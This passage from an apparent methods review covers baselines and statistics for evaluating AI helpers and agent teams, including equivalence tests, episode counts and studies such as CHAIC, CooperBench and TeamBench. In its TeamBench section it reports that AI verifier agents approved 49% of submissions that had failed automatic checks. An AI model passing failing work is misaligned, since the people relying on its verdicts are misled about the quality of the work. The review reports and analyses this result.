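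Two extra runs would help show whether the trained helper struggles to infer the goal or to act on it. In one, researchers give the helper the true goal. If its score rises sharply, the problem was inferring the goal. In the other, they give the helper's inferred goal to a competent planner. If that raises the score, the problem was execution.

Cao and colleagues came close to the first of these tests by running nearly the same planner with goals from three different sources. The pair completed 4.3% of tasks when the planner followed a random goal, 17.8% with a predicted goal and 59.3% with the true goal. The planner could evidently give useful help, but poor goal information limited it, even though the predictor was 83.6% accurate on recorded data. Accuracy on recorded data is therefore a weak guide to how much a prediction will help in a live task, where one wrong guess can waste several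 of the 30 available steps.

Newer models can have this problem too. In *MindZero*, the GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash helpers constantly changed their guesses. Recording how often the inferred goal changes would catch this, but measuring the accuracy of individual guesses might not.

An assistant can also beat a random helper without understanding its partner any better. In CHAIC's task with no constraint, the score was 65% with a helper that used GPT-4 and a model for recognising the partner's actions, and 52% with the random helper. The GPT-4 helper did better because it delivered more objects. Only 25% of them were ones the main agent wanted, almost the same as the random helper's 24%. With the rule-based goal-blind helper, the score was 64%. Beating random in this task is evidence that an assistant can fetch things, but little evidence that it worked out what its partner wanted.

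### A partner who needs no help

Every assistant will look like a random one if the partner already scores as high as the task allows. Running an oracle helper tests for this. If the oracle also ties with the random helper, scores on the task don't separate good help from bad. CHAIC's oracle beat the random helper by 22 to 39 points in every task, so its learned helpers could have scored well above random.

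When a study has no oracle, another assistant's score can sometimes show that better help was possible. Myers and colleagues did not include an oracle in Overcooked, but their new method scored 22 points more than the random helper in the cramped room, so better help was possible there than AvE or reward inference gave. The evidence from the coordination ring is weaker because all four assistants scored between 5.7 and 8.4. The partner may have been too weak, or the layout too difficult, for most assistants to make much difference.

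If an oracle shows no room for improvement, researchers can make the task harder by shortening the time limit or using a less able partner. They then have to retest the random helper, since its score will change too.

### A score that misses the help

An assistant may save its partner effort, finish sooner or prevent an accident without raising the main score. An evaluation can detect these benefits by measuring them for both the random helper and the trained one. In CHAIC's shopping task, deliveries reached 50% with the GPT-4o helper and 39% with the random helper. But the main agent's child was away 39% of the time with the GPT-4o helper and 32% with the random one, so someone who cared mainly about the child might prefer the random helper.

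Cao and colleagues try to measure restraint, since people may not want a robot to do things they can do themselves. Their "helping necessity" score is meant to measure how much of the helper's work the main agent could not have done alone. Two versions of their model had almost the same success rate, 48.3% and 48.8%, so success rate alone would suggest that training one of them to hold back made little difference. But that version scored 49.8% on helping necessity, compared with 45.5% for the other.

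The necessity figures need some caution. Under the published formula, each run scores between 0 and 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, so average necessity cannot exceed the success rate. The reported average does exceed it for several helpers, including the one trained to hold back, so Cao and colleagues presumably calculated it in some other way. Readers need to know exactly what a secondary measure like this counts before they can use it to explain a tie.

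### Why scoring below random is informative

A reliable score below random is often easier to interpret than a tie. It shows that the assistant's behaviour affects the result, and that something the assistant does consistently is making the result worse. If the random helper has the same actions and skills, training probably had an effect, because an assistant that had learned nothing should score about the same as the random one.

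One likely cause is that the trained assistant gets stuck in a bad position. If it has learned to prefer a doorway, it can stay there for the whole episode, whereas a random helper will probably wander out again. In the cramped room, Myers and colleagues describe a partner who has to pass ingredients and dishes through a narrow corridor. AvE's score of 5.13 there would fit an assistant that stood in the way, but this is a guess because they do not report where it stood. Recordings of the assistant's position would settle the question. Having the assistant take a random action 10% of the time might also settle it, since a higher score would indicate that it had been getting stuck.

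A competent assistant can also persist with the wrong goal. In the *Smart Help* tests, the random-goal planner had about 18 successes, compared with 31 for the helper that picked commands at random. The planner stepped in on 1.5% of the occasions when the main agent needed help, about a quarter as often as the random helper. A planner with the wrong goal may spend the whole episode on something irrelevant, while a helper that keeps trying different things will occasionally do the right one.

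The training objective may be wrong for the task. Myers and colleagues point out that changing one sign in their method would produce an assistant that reduces its partner's influence. A programming mistake could have the same effect. Researchers can check for this by plotting the assistant's training reward against the team's score. If the reward rises while the score falls below random, the assistant is learning its objective, but the objective is wrong. If neither improves, the training has probably failed.

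### Coding assistants trained for empowerment

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later applied the same idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, training language models to suggest the next piece of a program. Their method, Empower, teaches the assistant to complete only predictable text and to stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. It finds the longest continuation of a program to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then trains the assistant to produce that continuation.

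In the simulated tests, another language model played the programmer. In each of at most 50 rounds, it could accept or reject the assistant's suggestion and then write up to ten tokens (short pieces of text) of its own. The table shows the percentage of 554 programming problems solved with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points.

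| Assistant | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Empower | 28.2 |
| Untrained | 17.0 |
| Untrained, suggestions of up to 10 tokens | 15.6 |
| Trained on continuations of random length | 11.2 |
| Trained on 10-token continuations | 10.4 |
| Trained on 20-token continuations | 9.7 |

Ellis and colleagues trained one of these assistants on continuations between 1 and 30 tokens long, taken from real attempts at the problem. Only the length was random, so the assistant is not a random baseline, although it sounds like one. The study has no assistant that makes random suggestions, and it reports no score for the simulated programmer alone.

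Empower clearly beats the other assistants, but the table doesn't show whether the weaker ones helped at all. All three assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length did worse than the untrained model. If the programmer would solve 17% of the problems alone, the untrained model added nothing and those three did harm, but if the programmer would solve only 5%, all four helped.

Ellis and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that an assistant whose suggestions the programmer often rejects can appear good because the programmer solves the problem independently. Their answer is a discounted pass rate, which gives a failed program 0 and a correct one:

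0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who writes a correct 300-token program without help scores 0.86. If the same programmer also has to read 2,000 tokens of useless suggestions, the score falls to 0.70. The measure can therefore distinguish a useless assistant from no assistant even when both lead to the same number of correct programs. The solo baseline is still necessary because readers need to know what the programmer would have scored alone.

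Both missing comparisons would be easy to run in this setup. For the random baseline, the assistant could suggest code from solutions to other problems, matched in length to Empower's suggestions. For the solo baseline, the programmer would work without suggestions. But the limit of ten tokens per round would need to change, because a programmer working alone could write at most 500 tokens in 50 rounds. Some solutions might be longer than that, and the assistant would then get credit for overcoming a limit that the experiment imposed.

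Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower with 18 people, who worked on a problem for 25 minutes without an assistant, then for 15 minutes each with Empower and an untrained model limited to 20-token suggestions. 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. The paper does not report how far they got without help, but that comparison would favour the assistants anyway, because participants had already spent 25 minutes on the same problem before getting any suggestions.

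## When does "no significant difference" show that two helpers are equal?

"No significant difference" shows that two helpers are equal only if the study also rules out every difference large enough to matter, which small studies can rarely do. In CHAIC's task with no constraint, the main agent delivered 53% of the wanted objects alone and 52% with a random helper. Each figure is an average over only 12 test episodes, and another 12 would have given different averages.

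### Why a failed significance test is not enough

The standard error of an average estimates how far it would typically move if researchers repeated the study with new episodes. Du and colleagues report standard errors of 3 points for the solo score and 4 points for the score with the random helper. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 points

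The difference is therefore −1 point with a standard error of 5. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −11 to +9 points.

A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the true difference were zero. The observed difference of 1 point is not surprising (p = 0.84), but it would also be unsurprising if the random helper truly raised or lowered the score by 5 points. With errors this large, the test would detect a real 5-point difference only about 17% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the real difference would have to be 14 points, which is more than half of the task's 24-point headroom.

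Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give a similar example from medicine in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. They compare heart rates in two small groups and get p = 0.28, which many articles would report as no difference. But the data can't rule out a difference of more than 3 beats per minute, the most they treat as unimportant in this example.

Even identical scores may not show that two helpers are equal. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) tested 12 models as assistants that talk a simulated person through everyday tasks. Four models scored 20% on tasks that need step-by-step guidance. The benchmark has 120 tasks in six categories, apparently 20 in each, so each of these models would have succeeded on four. If their results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between any two of them runs from about −25 to +25 percentage points.

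### Testing for equality within a margin

No experiment on a sample can show that a true difference is exactly zero, but an experiment can show that the difference is smaller than a chosen amount. This is called equivalence testing. It comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common method, two one-sided tests:

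1. Choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results. This is the largest difference that would still count as no difference in practice.
2. Add the margin to the observed difference and divide by the standard error. A result above 1.645 rules out a true difference at or below the negative margin.
3. Subtract the margin from the observed difference and divide by the standard error. A result below −1.645 rules out a true difference at or above the positive margin.
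4. Conclude that the two helpers are equal within the margin only if both tests succeed.

The cut-off of 1.645 gives each test a 5% error rate in large samples. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

With a margin of 5 points, the two results for CHAIC's task with no constraint are (−1 + 5)/5 = 0.8 and (−1 − 5)/5 = −1.2, and neither reaches its cut-off. The 90% interval runs from about −9 to +7 points, so the experiment does not show equality within 5 points. No pair of average scores could have shown it, because the interval extends 8 points to each side of the observed difference, which is more than the 5-point margin. A more exact calculation for 12 episodes makes the interval slightly wider.

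An equivalence test supplements the ordinary test, and both can succeed on the same data. For example, a very large study might find that a helper lowers the score by 1 point, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to −0.5. This loss is real but too small to matter. If neither test succeeds, as in the CHAIC example, the result is inconclusive.

The hardest step is choosing the margin. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule and ask researchers to justify their choice. Some fields have a standard margin. In drug testing, for example, two drugs count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their measured averages lies between 0.80 and 1.25. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin based on patients' own judgements. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, patients call themselves slightly better once their score changes by 9 millimetres.

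A margin of 5 points, or about half an object per episode, is a fifth of the headroom in CHAIC's task with no constraint, so a strict reader might want a narrower one. Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical or theoretical limit can use the smallest effect they have the resources to test reliably. For this task, that would be about 15 points. A random helper could then close half the headroom and still count as equal to no helper. It is safer to set the margin from the headroom and then work out how many episodes the study needs.

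### How many episodes the test needs

If the true difference is zero, the number of episodes needed in each condition is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the episode scores in the two conditions. For a 5% error rate, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of showing equality (80% power), z₂ is 1.282. The formula is Lakens's, written in points and with a separate standard deviation for each condition.

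Assuming 12 independent episodes per condition, multiplying each standard error by √12 recovers the standard deviations, which are 10.4 points alone and 13.9 with the random helper. Their squares add up to 300, so:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 300 / 5² = 102.8

The test needs 103 episodes per condition, almost nine times as many as CHAIC used. Detecting a real 5-point difference with the same power would take 95 episodes per condition.

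The requirement is only about 103 episodes because CHAIC's standard errors are rounded to the nearest point, and the unrounded values could put it anywhere between 77 and 134. If the random helper truly changes the score by 2 points, 103 episodes give a 54% chance of showing equality instead of 80%. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of the headroom, or 2.4 points, raises the requirement to about 450 episodes. CHAIC's generator can produce as many episodes as researchers want, so the limit is computing time.

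### Pooling the CHAIC tasks

Combining several tasks gives a more precise answer to the broader question of whether random help changes the score on average. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when the random helper joins the main agent.

| Task | Change | Standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −1 | 5.0 | −9 to +7 |
| Low target | −1 | 5.0 | −9 to +7 |
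| High target | −3 | 3.6 | −9 to +3 |
| High container | −1 | 4.2 | −8 to +6 |
| High goal location | +5 | 6.4 | −6 to +16 |
| Shopping | +2 | 2.8 | −3 to +7 |
| Obstacle | +14 | 5.7 | +5 to +23 |
| Moving house | +31 | 6.4 | +20 to +42 |
| Average of the first six | +0.2 | 1.9 | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Average of all eight | +5.8 | 1.8 | +2.8 to +8.7 |

None of the eight intervals for single tasks fits inside a margin of 5 points, but the interval for the average of the first six tasks does. The standard error of that average is one-sixth of the square root of the sum of the six squared standard errors. On this calculation, the random helper and no helper are equal within 5 points on average across those six tasks.

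The average over the six tasks is weak evidence because they were selected for showing little change. Leaving out the two tasks with large gains was bound to bring the average closer to zero. Including them reverses the conclusion, since the random helper then raises the score by almost 6 points and the interval excludes zero.

Selecting tasks by their results can make two helpers look equal even when all the tasks are alike. Suppose a random helper truly adds 6 points in each of eight tasks, and each measurement has a standard error of 5. Dropping the two highest results lowers the expected average of the rest from 6 points to about 4. The calculated interval does not correct for this shift, so it will exclude the true value more often than it should.

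The two omitted tasks give a random helper unusual ways to be useful, which is a reason to treat them separately. But this reason would be stronger if researchers had stated it before seeing the scores. They could still test the idea properly by fixing the list of six tasks and the margin now, then running new episodes.

A pooled average also doesn't show the effect in each task. It would be close to zero if random help had no effect in any task, or if it helped in some tasks and did harm in others.

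### Running both conditions on the same episodes

Some houses are harder than others. If the main agent does badly in a large house both alone and with a helper, comparing the two results for that house removes much of the variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for such a paired comparison:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

The correlation r measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together from episode to episode. When r is zero, the formula gives the same 5 points as before.

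| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Episodes needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 24 |

CHAIC's conditions probably share the same 12 test episodes, so the intervals above may be too wide. CHAIC reports a standard error for each condition but not the correlation between conditions, which the paired calculation needs. If that correlation were 0.8, the 90% interval for the task with no constraint would run from about −5 to +3, right at the edge of the margin. Anyone with the episode scores could calculate the paired interval without running the simulator again.

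Giving both conditions the same random seed may not be enough to pair them if the helper's actions change the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

### Repeated runs

An agent can get different results on the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 coding-agent setups ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied when they set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same text every time. In one case, two runs differed by a few words of reasoning near the start, then searched different parts of the code, and one solved the task while the other failed.

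Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and choosing the number of runs based on the smallest improvement researchers want to detect. With the typical variation they measured, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. By the formula above, showing that two agents are equal to within 2 points would take about 10 runs of each, and to within 1 point about 39.

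Those numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions. More runs reduce the first, but only more questions reduce the second. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing the results and averaging over many answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

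Repeated runs are especially useful with a random helper, because its choices change completely from one run to the next. Suppose that the helper's true effect varies between houses with a standard deviation of 6 points, that luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points to each run, and that the main agent always gets the same score in a given house when it works alone. With 12 houses and one run in each, the standard error of the average change is 3.4 points. Ten runs per house reduce it to 2.0 points, but getting below 1.7 would require more houses.

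The ten runs in one house are not independent, and treating all 120 runs as if they were would give a standard error of 1.1 points, about half the correct value. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for data grouped like this. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. CHAIC's indoor episodes may need the same correction if several of them share a floor plan.

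### Training seeds

Helpers trained with the same method can also vary in quality if training begins from different random starting points, called seeds. An interval based only on episodes describes one trained copy, so it can't show that the training method is no better than random.

Suppose the average score of a trained copy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points. Testing one copy in 1,000 episodes gives a precise estimate of that copy's score, but the estimate for the method still has a standard error of at least 6 points. Training ten copies reduces this part of the error to 1.9 points. The random helper has no training seed, so this part of the error comes entirely from the trained helper.

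A claim about a training method needs results from several training seeds, although someone deciding whether to use one finished assistant can ignore the other seeds. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) points out that variation between seeds made reported improvements in deep reinforcement learning hard to interpret years before language-model agents appeared. Its experiment repeats each pairing 52 times on a single task, which measures run-to-run variation well but gives no information about other tasks.

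### Checking the error bars

All of these calculations depend on a correct standard error. If a study reports none, as with the random helper in the Overcooked table, an equivalence test is impossible. A published standard error can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. That finding may not carry over to household simulators. But if the pooled standard error of 1.9 points were 40% too small, the correct value would be 3.2, and the 90% interval for the six tasks would run from −5.0 to +5.4, too wide to fit inside the margin.

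The same paper uses a null test to look for such problems. It compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. A study of assistants could do this with two batches of random-helper runs. If its method finds a significant difference between such batches much more than 5% of the time, its intervals are too narrow.

### Skewed scores and several tests

The usual confidence intervals rely on averages varying roughly symmetrically. This works well with hundreds of episodes but can fail with 12. In CHAIC's obstacle task, the main agent working alone delivered an average of 7%, with a standard error of 4 points. With 12 episodes, that implies a standard deviation between episodes of about 14 points, twice the average, although no episode can score below zero. The main agent probably delivered nothing in most episodes and a fair amount in a few. The usual 95% interval runs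 from −1% to 15%, so it includes impossible negative values.

For skewed scores, researchers often use a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed episodes, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average changes. But a bootstrap can't include rare outcomes that didn't occur in the 12 episodes. Tests based on ranks are less affected by extreme scores, but they measure something different, such as which helper tends to do better in a randomly chosen pair of episodes.

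One unusual task can also produce most of a difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on average and by 0.300 on a single task. The run was not repeated, so it is unclear whether the larger lead was stable. Looking at the difference on each task would reveal such a case.

Testing a helper on many tasks raises the chance of a false finding. If the helper makes no difference in any of eight tasks, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of finding at least one significant difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for every comparison in the study, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest of eight p-values with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on until a p-value exceeds its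 threshold.

Equivalence tests need the same correction for multiple testing when researchers test many tasks and report whichever ones pass. A claim that two helpers are equal in every task doesn't need it, because every test has to pass. But that claim is hard to establish, since with 80% power in each of six independent tasks, the chance of passing all six is only 26%.

### Bayesian alternatives

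A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the difference lies inside the margin. It combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each difference was beforehand. If the prior treats all differences as equally plausible, there is a 67% probability that the random helper is within 5 points of no helper in the task with no constraint, which is some support for equality but far from proof. The same calculation gives 99% for the average of the six pooled tasks, although it does not correct for how those tasks were chosen.

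A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a difference of exactly zero with how well they fit a range of other possible differences, so the result depends on that range. If the prior for those differences is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the data favour exact equality by 1.4 to 1. If the standard deviation is 24 points, as wide as the headroom, the same data favour it by 4.8 to 1. A study that reports a Bayes factor should therefore show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

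Lakens notes that equivalence tests let researchers study the absence of an effect without adopting Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian probability that the difference lies within the margin may still be easier to use when someone has to act on an inconclusive result. Both methods need a margin, and 12 episodes provide less information than 100 with either one.

### Equal averages with different outcomes

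Two helpers can have equal averages and very different effects. Suppose a main agent works in 12 houses. A random helper raises the score from 20% to 60% in three of them, lowers it from 80% to 40% in another three and changes nothing in the rest. The average change is zero, although half the results moved by 40 points. With about 275 episodes following this pattern, an equivalence test would have an 80% chance of showing that the averages are equal within 5 points. That conclusion would be correct, but a person in a house where the score fell would be much better off without the helper.

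In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, and one using Devstral-2 solved 35.4%. Over ten runs each, the 90% interval for the difference is about −0.2 to +2.2 points, so their averages on these tasks are nearly the same. But with five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and Devstral-2 solved 60.3%. DeepSWE-preview solved fewer different tasks, but solved them more consistently.

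CHAIC's results weakly suggest that random help makes outcomes less predictable. In the task with no constraint, the standard deviation between episodes is about 10 points without a helper and 14 with the random helper. With 12 episodes, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the high goal location task shows the opposite pattern.

Plotting the change in each episode would show whether a zero average hides large gains and losses. Explaining them requires repeated runs in each house, because a random helper may help in one run of an episode and hurt in the next. If the runs in a house keep producing gains, something about that house makes random help useful, but if they switch between gains and losses, the cause is chance in the helper's actions.

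## What does it show when one agent matches a team?

When one agent scores as well as a team, dividing the job has no net benefit under those conditions, but the tie alone does not show why. The job may need only one agent, or the team may lose as much by coordinating as it gains by sharing the work. The solo agent may also have had information or computing time that the team lacked.

A team of AI agents often has no main agent, because its members share one job. The solo baseline is then usually one agent doing the whole job, which is more work than any single team member has.

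### Two programmers or one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested five language models on 652 programming tasks. Each task is to add two features to the same piece of open-source software. In the team condition, two agents build one feature each in separate copies of the code and can message each other. Software then merges their changes, and the team succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

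The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 5 | 27% |

Overall, the teams solved 46% fewer tasks than the solo agents. The paper gives several figures for the loss: 30% on average in the abstract, about 50% for the leading models, and 41% in an appendix that weights all difficulty levels equally. Qwen3-30B has the smallest gap between team and solo results, but only because it solved so few tasks alone that a team could not do much worse.

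The teams lost even though they had enough actions. Each agent could take up to 100, so a pair could take 200, and raising the limit did not improve the results. But the solo agent had two advantages. It saw both feature descriptions, while each team member saw only its own, and it did not have to merge separate sets of changes.

Messaging between the agents made almost no difference to how many tasks the teams solved, with an average of 17.1% with messaging and 17.6% without it. Messaging did reduce conflicting edits for most models, but the agents talked mainly about where to edit and too little about what the code should do. In one case, two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would change. One agent reported the wrong default value for a new setting, and the other never corrected it.

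Splitting the work does not have to lower performance this much. In a later version of the study, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3.

Larger teams did worse still. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also added a feature that had to pass, some of this fall would be expected even without coordination problems. Assuming features pass or fail independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, so three would all pass 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates are lower, and coordination problems could explain the difference.

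Khatua and colleagues also found that the gap between solo agents and teams was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. They define a task's difficulty as the share of the five models that failed it alone, so the solo results determine both the difficulty and the solo scores used to calculate the gap. If no model solved a task alone, the solo score is zero and a team cannot do worse, so solo agents cannot have an advantage on the hardest tasks. The narrower gap on easy tasks is better evidence, because choosing tasks that solo agents had solved raises the solo scores and should have widened the gap.

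### Do teams help where solo agents struggle?

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams with three roles. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files. An executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief. A verifier checks the work against the requirements and decides whether it passes. File permissions enforce these limits. A solo agent has access to everything.

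In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, Gemini-3 Flash filled every role on 155 tasks, and the score was the share of automatic checks that the finished work passed. The team scored 0.5 percentage points higher than the solo agent on average, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers then sorted the tasks by solo score into five groups of 31. The team outscored the solo agent by 15.7 points in the lowest group (95% interval 5.8 to 25.7) and by 8.8 in the second, but scored 6.8 to 10.1 points lower in each of the other three. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles and hurt when it already performs well.

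Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the team were no better or worse on any kind of task. A solo agent's score on one run depends partly on luck. The lowest group includes some tasks on which the solo agent was unlucky. The team's separate run on those tasks will have average luck, so the team appears to gain. In the highest group, the solo agent was more often lucky, so the team appears to lose.

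Sorting the tasks with one solo run and comparing the team with another would remove the problem. Kim and colleagues do not describe a second solo run, and they subtract the same solo score that they used for sorting.

It is possible to estimate how much luck would produce the whole pattern. The team's result differs by 24.7 points between the lowest and highest groups. Solo scores range from 0 to 22% in the lowest group and from 90% upwards in the highest, so the two groups' average solo scores are between 68 and 100 points apart. If the team and the solo agent were equally good at every task, the expected difference in the team's result would be roughly:

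Difference = share of solo-score variance due to luck × distance between the groups' solo averages

Luck would therefore have to account for 25% to 36% of the variance, which is plausible. In another part of the study, 28.9% of team-task pairs switched between passing and failing across three seeds. If this means that the three runs did not all agree, variation between runs makes up about two thirds of the total variance in those pass-or-fail results. The figure for the main experiment could be much lower, because the seeds may also have changed details of the tasks and the share of checks passed is probably steadier than a pass-or-fail result.

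The ceiling on scores adds to the pattern, because when the solo agent already scores at least 90%, a team can gain at most 10 points but can lose 90.

The same problem affects a test of why teams help. If teams help because the planner passes on requirements, they should gain most on tasks where a solo agent needs those requirements. Kim and colleagues measured this need as the solo score minus the score of a restricted agent, which works alone without the full requirements. They found a correlation of −0.45 between this need and the team's gain over solo, and took it as evidence against the explanation. But the solo score is added when calculating the need and subtracted when calculating the gain, so even three unrelated sets of random scores with equal variance would give a correlation of −0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the planner contributes.

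The evidence against the verifier is stronger because it does not depend on sorting. Removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points on the same 155 tasks, which implies that a planner and executor without a verifier scored about 6 points more than the solo agent. In a related experiment with several models, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic checks. The full team therefore seems to score about the same as the solo agent because the harm from the final verification step offsets the benefit of dividing the work.

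### When the solo baseline is too weak

TeamBench also compares 13 models on 90 tasks. The table shows, for six of these models, the percentage of tasks on which the work passed every check.

| Model | Solo agent | Restricted agent | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.9 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 27.8 |
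| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

With GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team beat the solo agent by 16 to 20 points. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to luck. But the restricted agent did at least as well as the team, even though it worked alone and knew less than the solo agent, so the gains can't be attributed to teamwork.

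The solo setup apparently held these models back, but it is unclear why. Several models omitted the closing certificate that a solo agent has to produce, but Kim and colleagues counted those runs as passes if nothing else was wrong.

This also affects their Teamwork Necessity Index, which is the share of the solo agent's advantage that a team recovers:

Index = (team − restricted) / (solo − restricted)

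An index of 1 means that the team matched the solo agent. This is a success, because the team had to pass on information that the solo agent had from the start. The index only makes sense if the solo agent beats the restricted one, so Kim and colleagues summarise it only for tasks where the solo agent leads by more than 5 points. For four of the six models in the table, the solo agent scores lower on average than the restricted one.

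Kim and colleagues tried to strengthen the solo baseline on a smaller set of 28 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash. The ordinary solo agent scored 70.4%. Telling it to plan first lowered the score to 64.0%, and splitting its work into a reading phase and a building phase gave 69.8%. Neither change closed the gap with the team, which scored 75.4%, but Kim and colleagues do not describe either version as giving the solo agent the team's total budget.

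### Extra members with no extra ability

A team may tie with a solo agent because the extra members have nothing to add. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested an AI agent on 38 archaeology tasks that required answering a question from data tables. The agent worked alone or with one or two simulated colleagues. One colleague had instructions to act as a data specialist and the other as a researcher.

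| Team | Score | Score with added structure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| With data specialist | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| With researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| With both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The added structure consisted of a shared record of who knew what and a rule that certain actions needed a named colleague's approval.

Kotalwar and colleagues interpret the falling scores as process loss, psychologists' term for a group producing less than its members could because they coordinate badly. The evidence for a fall is weak, because the standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07. If the results are independent, the largest drop, from 0.71 to 0.63, is only about one standard error of the difference. The best structured team's lead over the solo agent is even smaller. Comparing the conditions task by task might give a clearer answer.

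The simulated colleagues used the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. An agent working alone could in principle make the same checks, so the tasks probably did not need a team. The solo agent took 5.6 actions on average, while the teams without added structure took between 7.2 and 7.6 and also exchanged messages. The structured team with both colleagues sent about 18 messages per session. Its score of 0.76 might come from the extra computation, which could be tested by giving a solo agent the same amount of computation.

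### Dividing the information

Some team tasks give each agent only part of the information it needs. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents copies of the same maze with about half the cells hidden in each. The agents had to talk and agree on a route. Another model extracted the route from their conversation, and the researchers checked it against the full maze. Of the 32 language models tested, many that solved mazes well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially severe in distilled models, which learn to imitate a larger model.

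If an agent's partner is a copy of itself, a difference in skill between the two can't explain a gap between solo and team performance. The meaning of the comparison also depends on what the solo agent sees. If it sees the complete maze, the comparison includes the effects of both communicating and combining two partial maps. If it sees both partial maps, it still has to combine them, so the comparison isolates the effect of dividing them between two agents.

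Davidson and colleagues found that weaker models did much better when a stronger one handled the first few steps of the conversation and then handed over to them. The weaker models evidently had some of the skills for the task but often started badly.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses the solo run as an entry test. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks, and each model first attempts every task alone with all the facts. The benchmark then scores a model only on the tasks it solved alone. In the baseline condition, the model works in a team with a scripted teammate who behaves well. In the test condition, the teammate causes a problem, such as withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut.

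| Model | Tasks solved alone | Baseline score (%) | Test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 212 | 86.1 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 64.6 | 19.1 |

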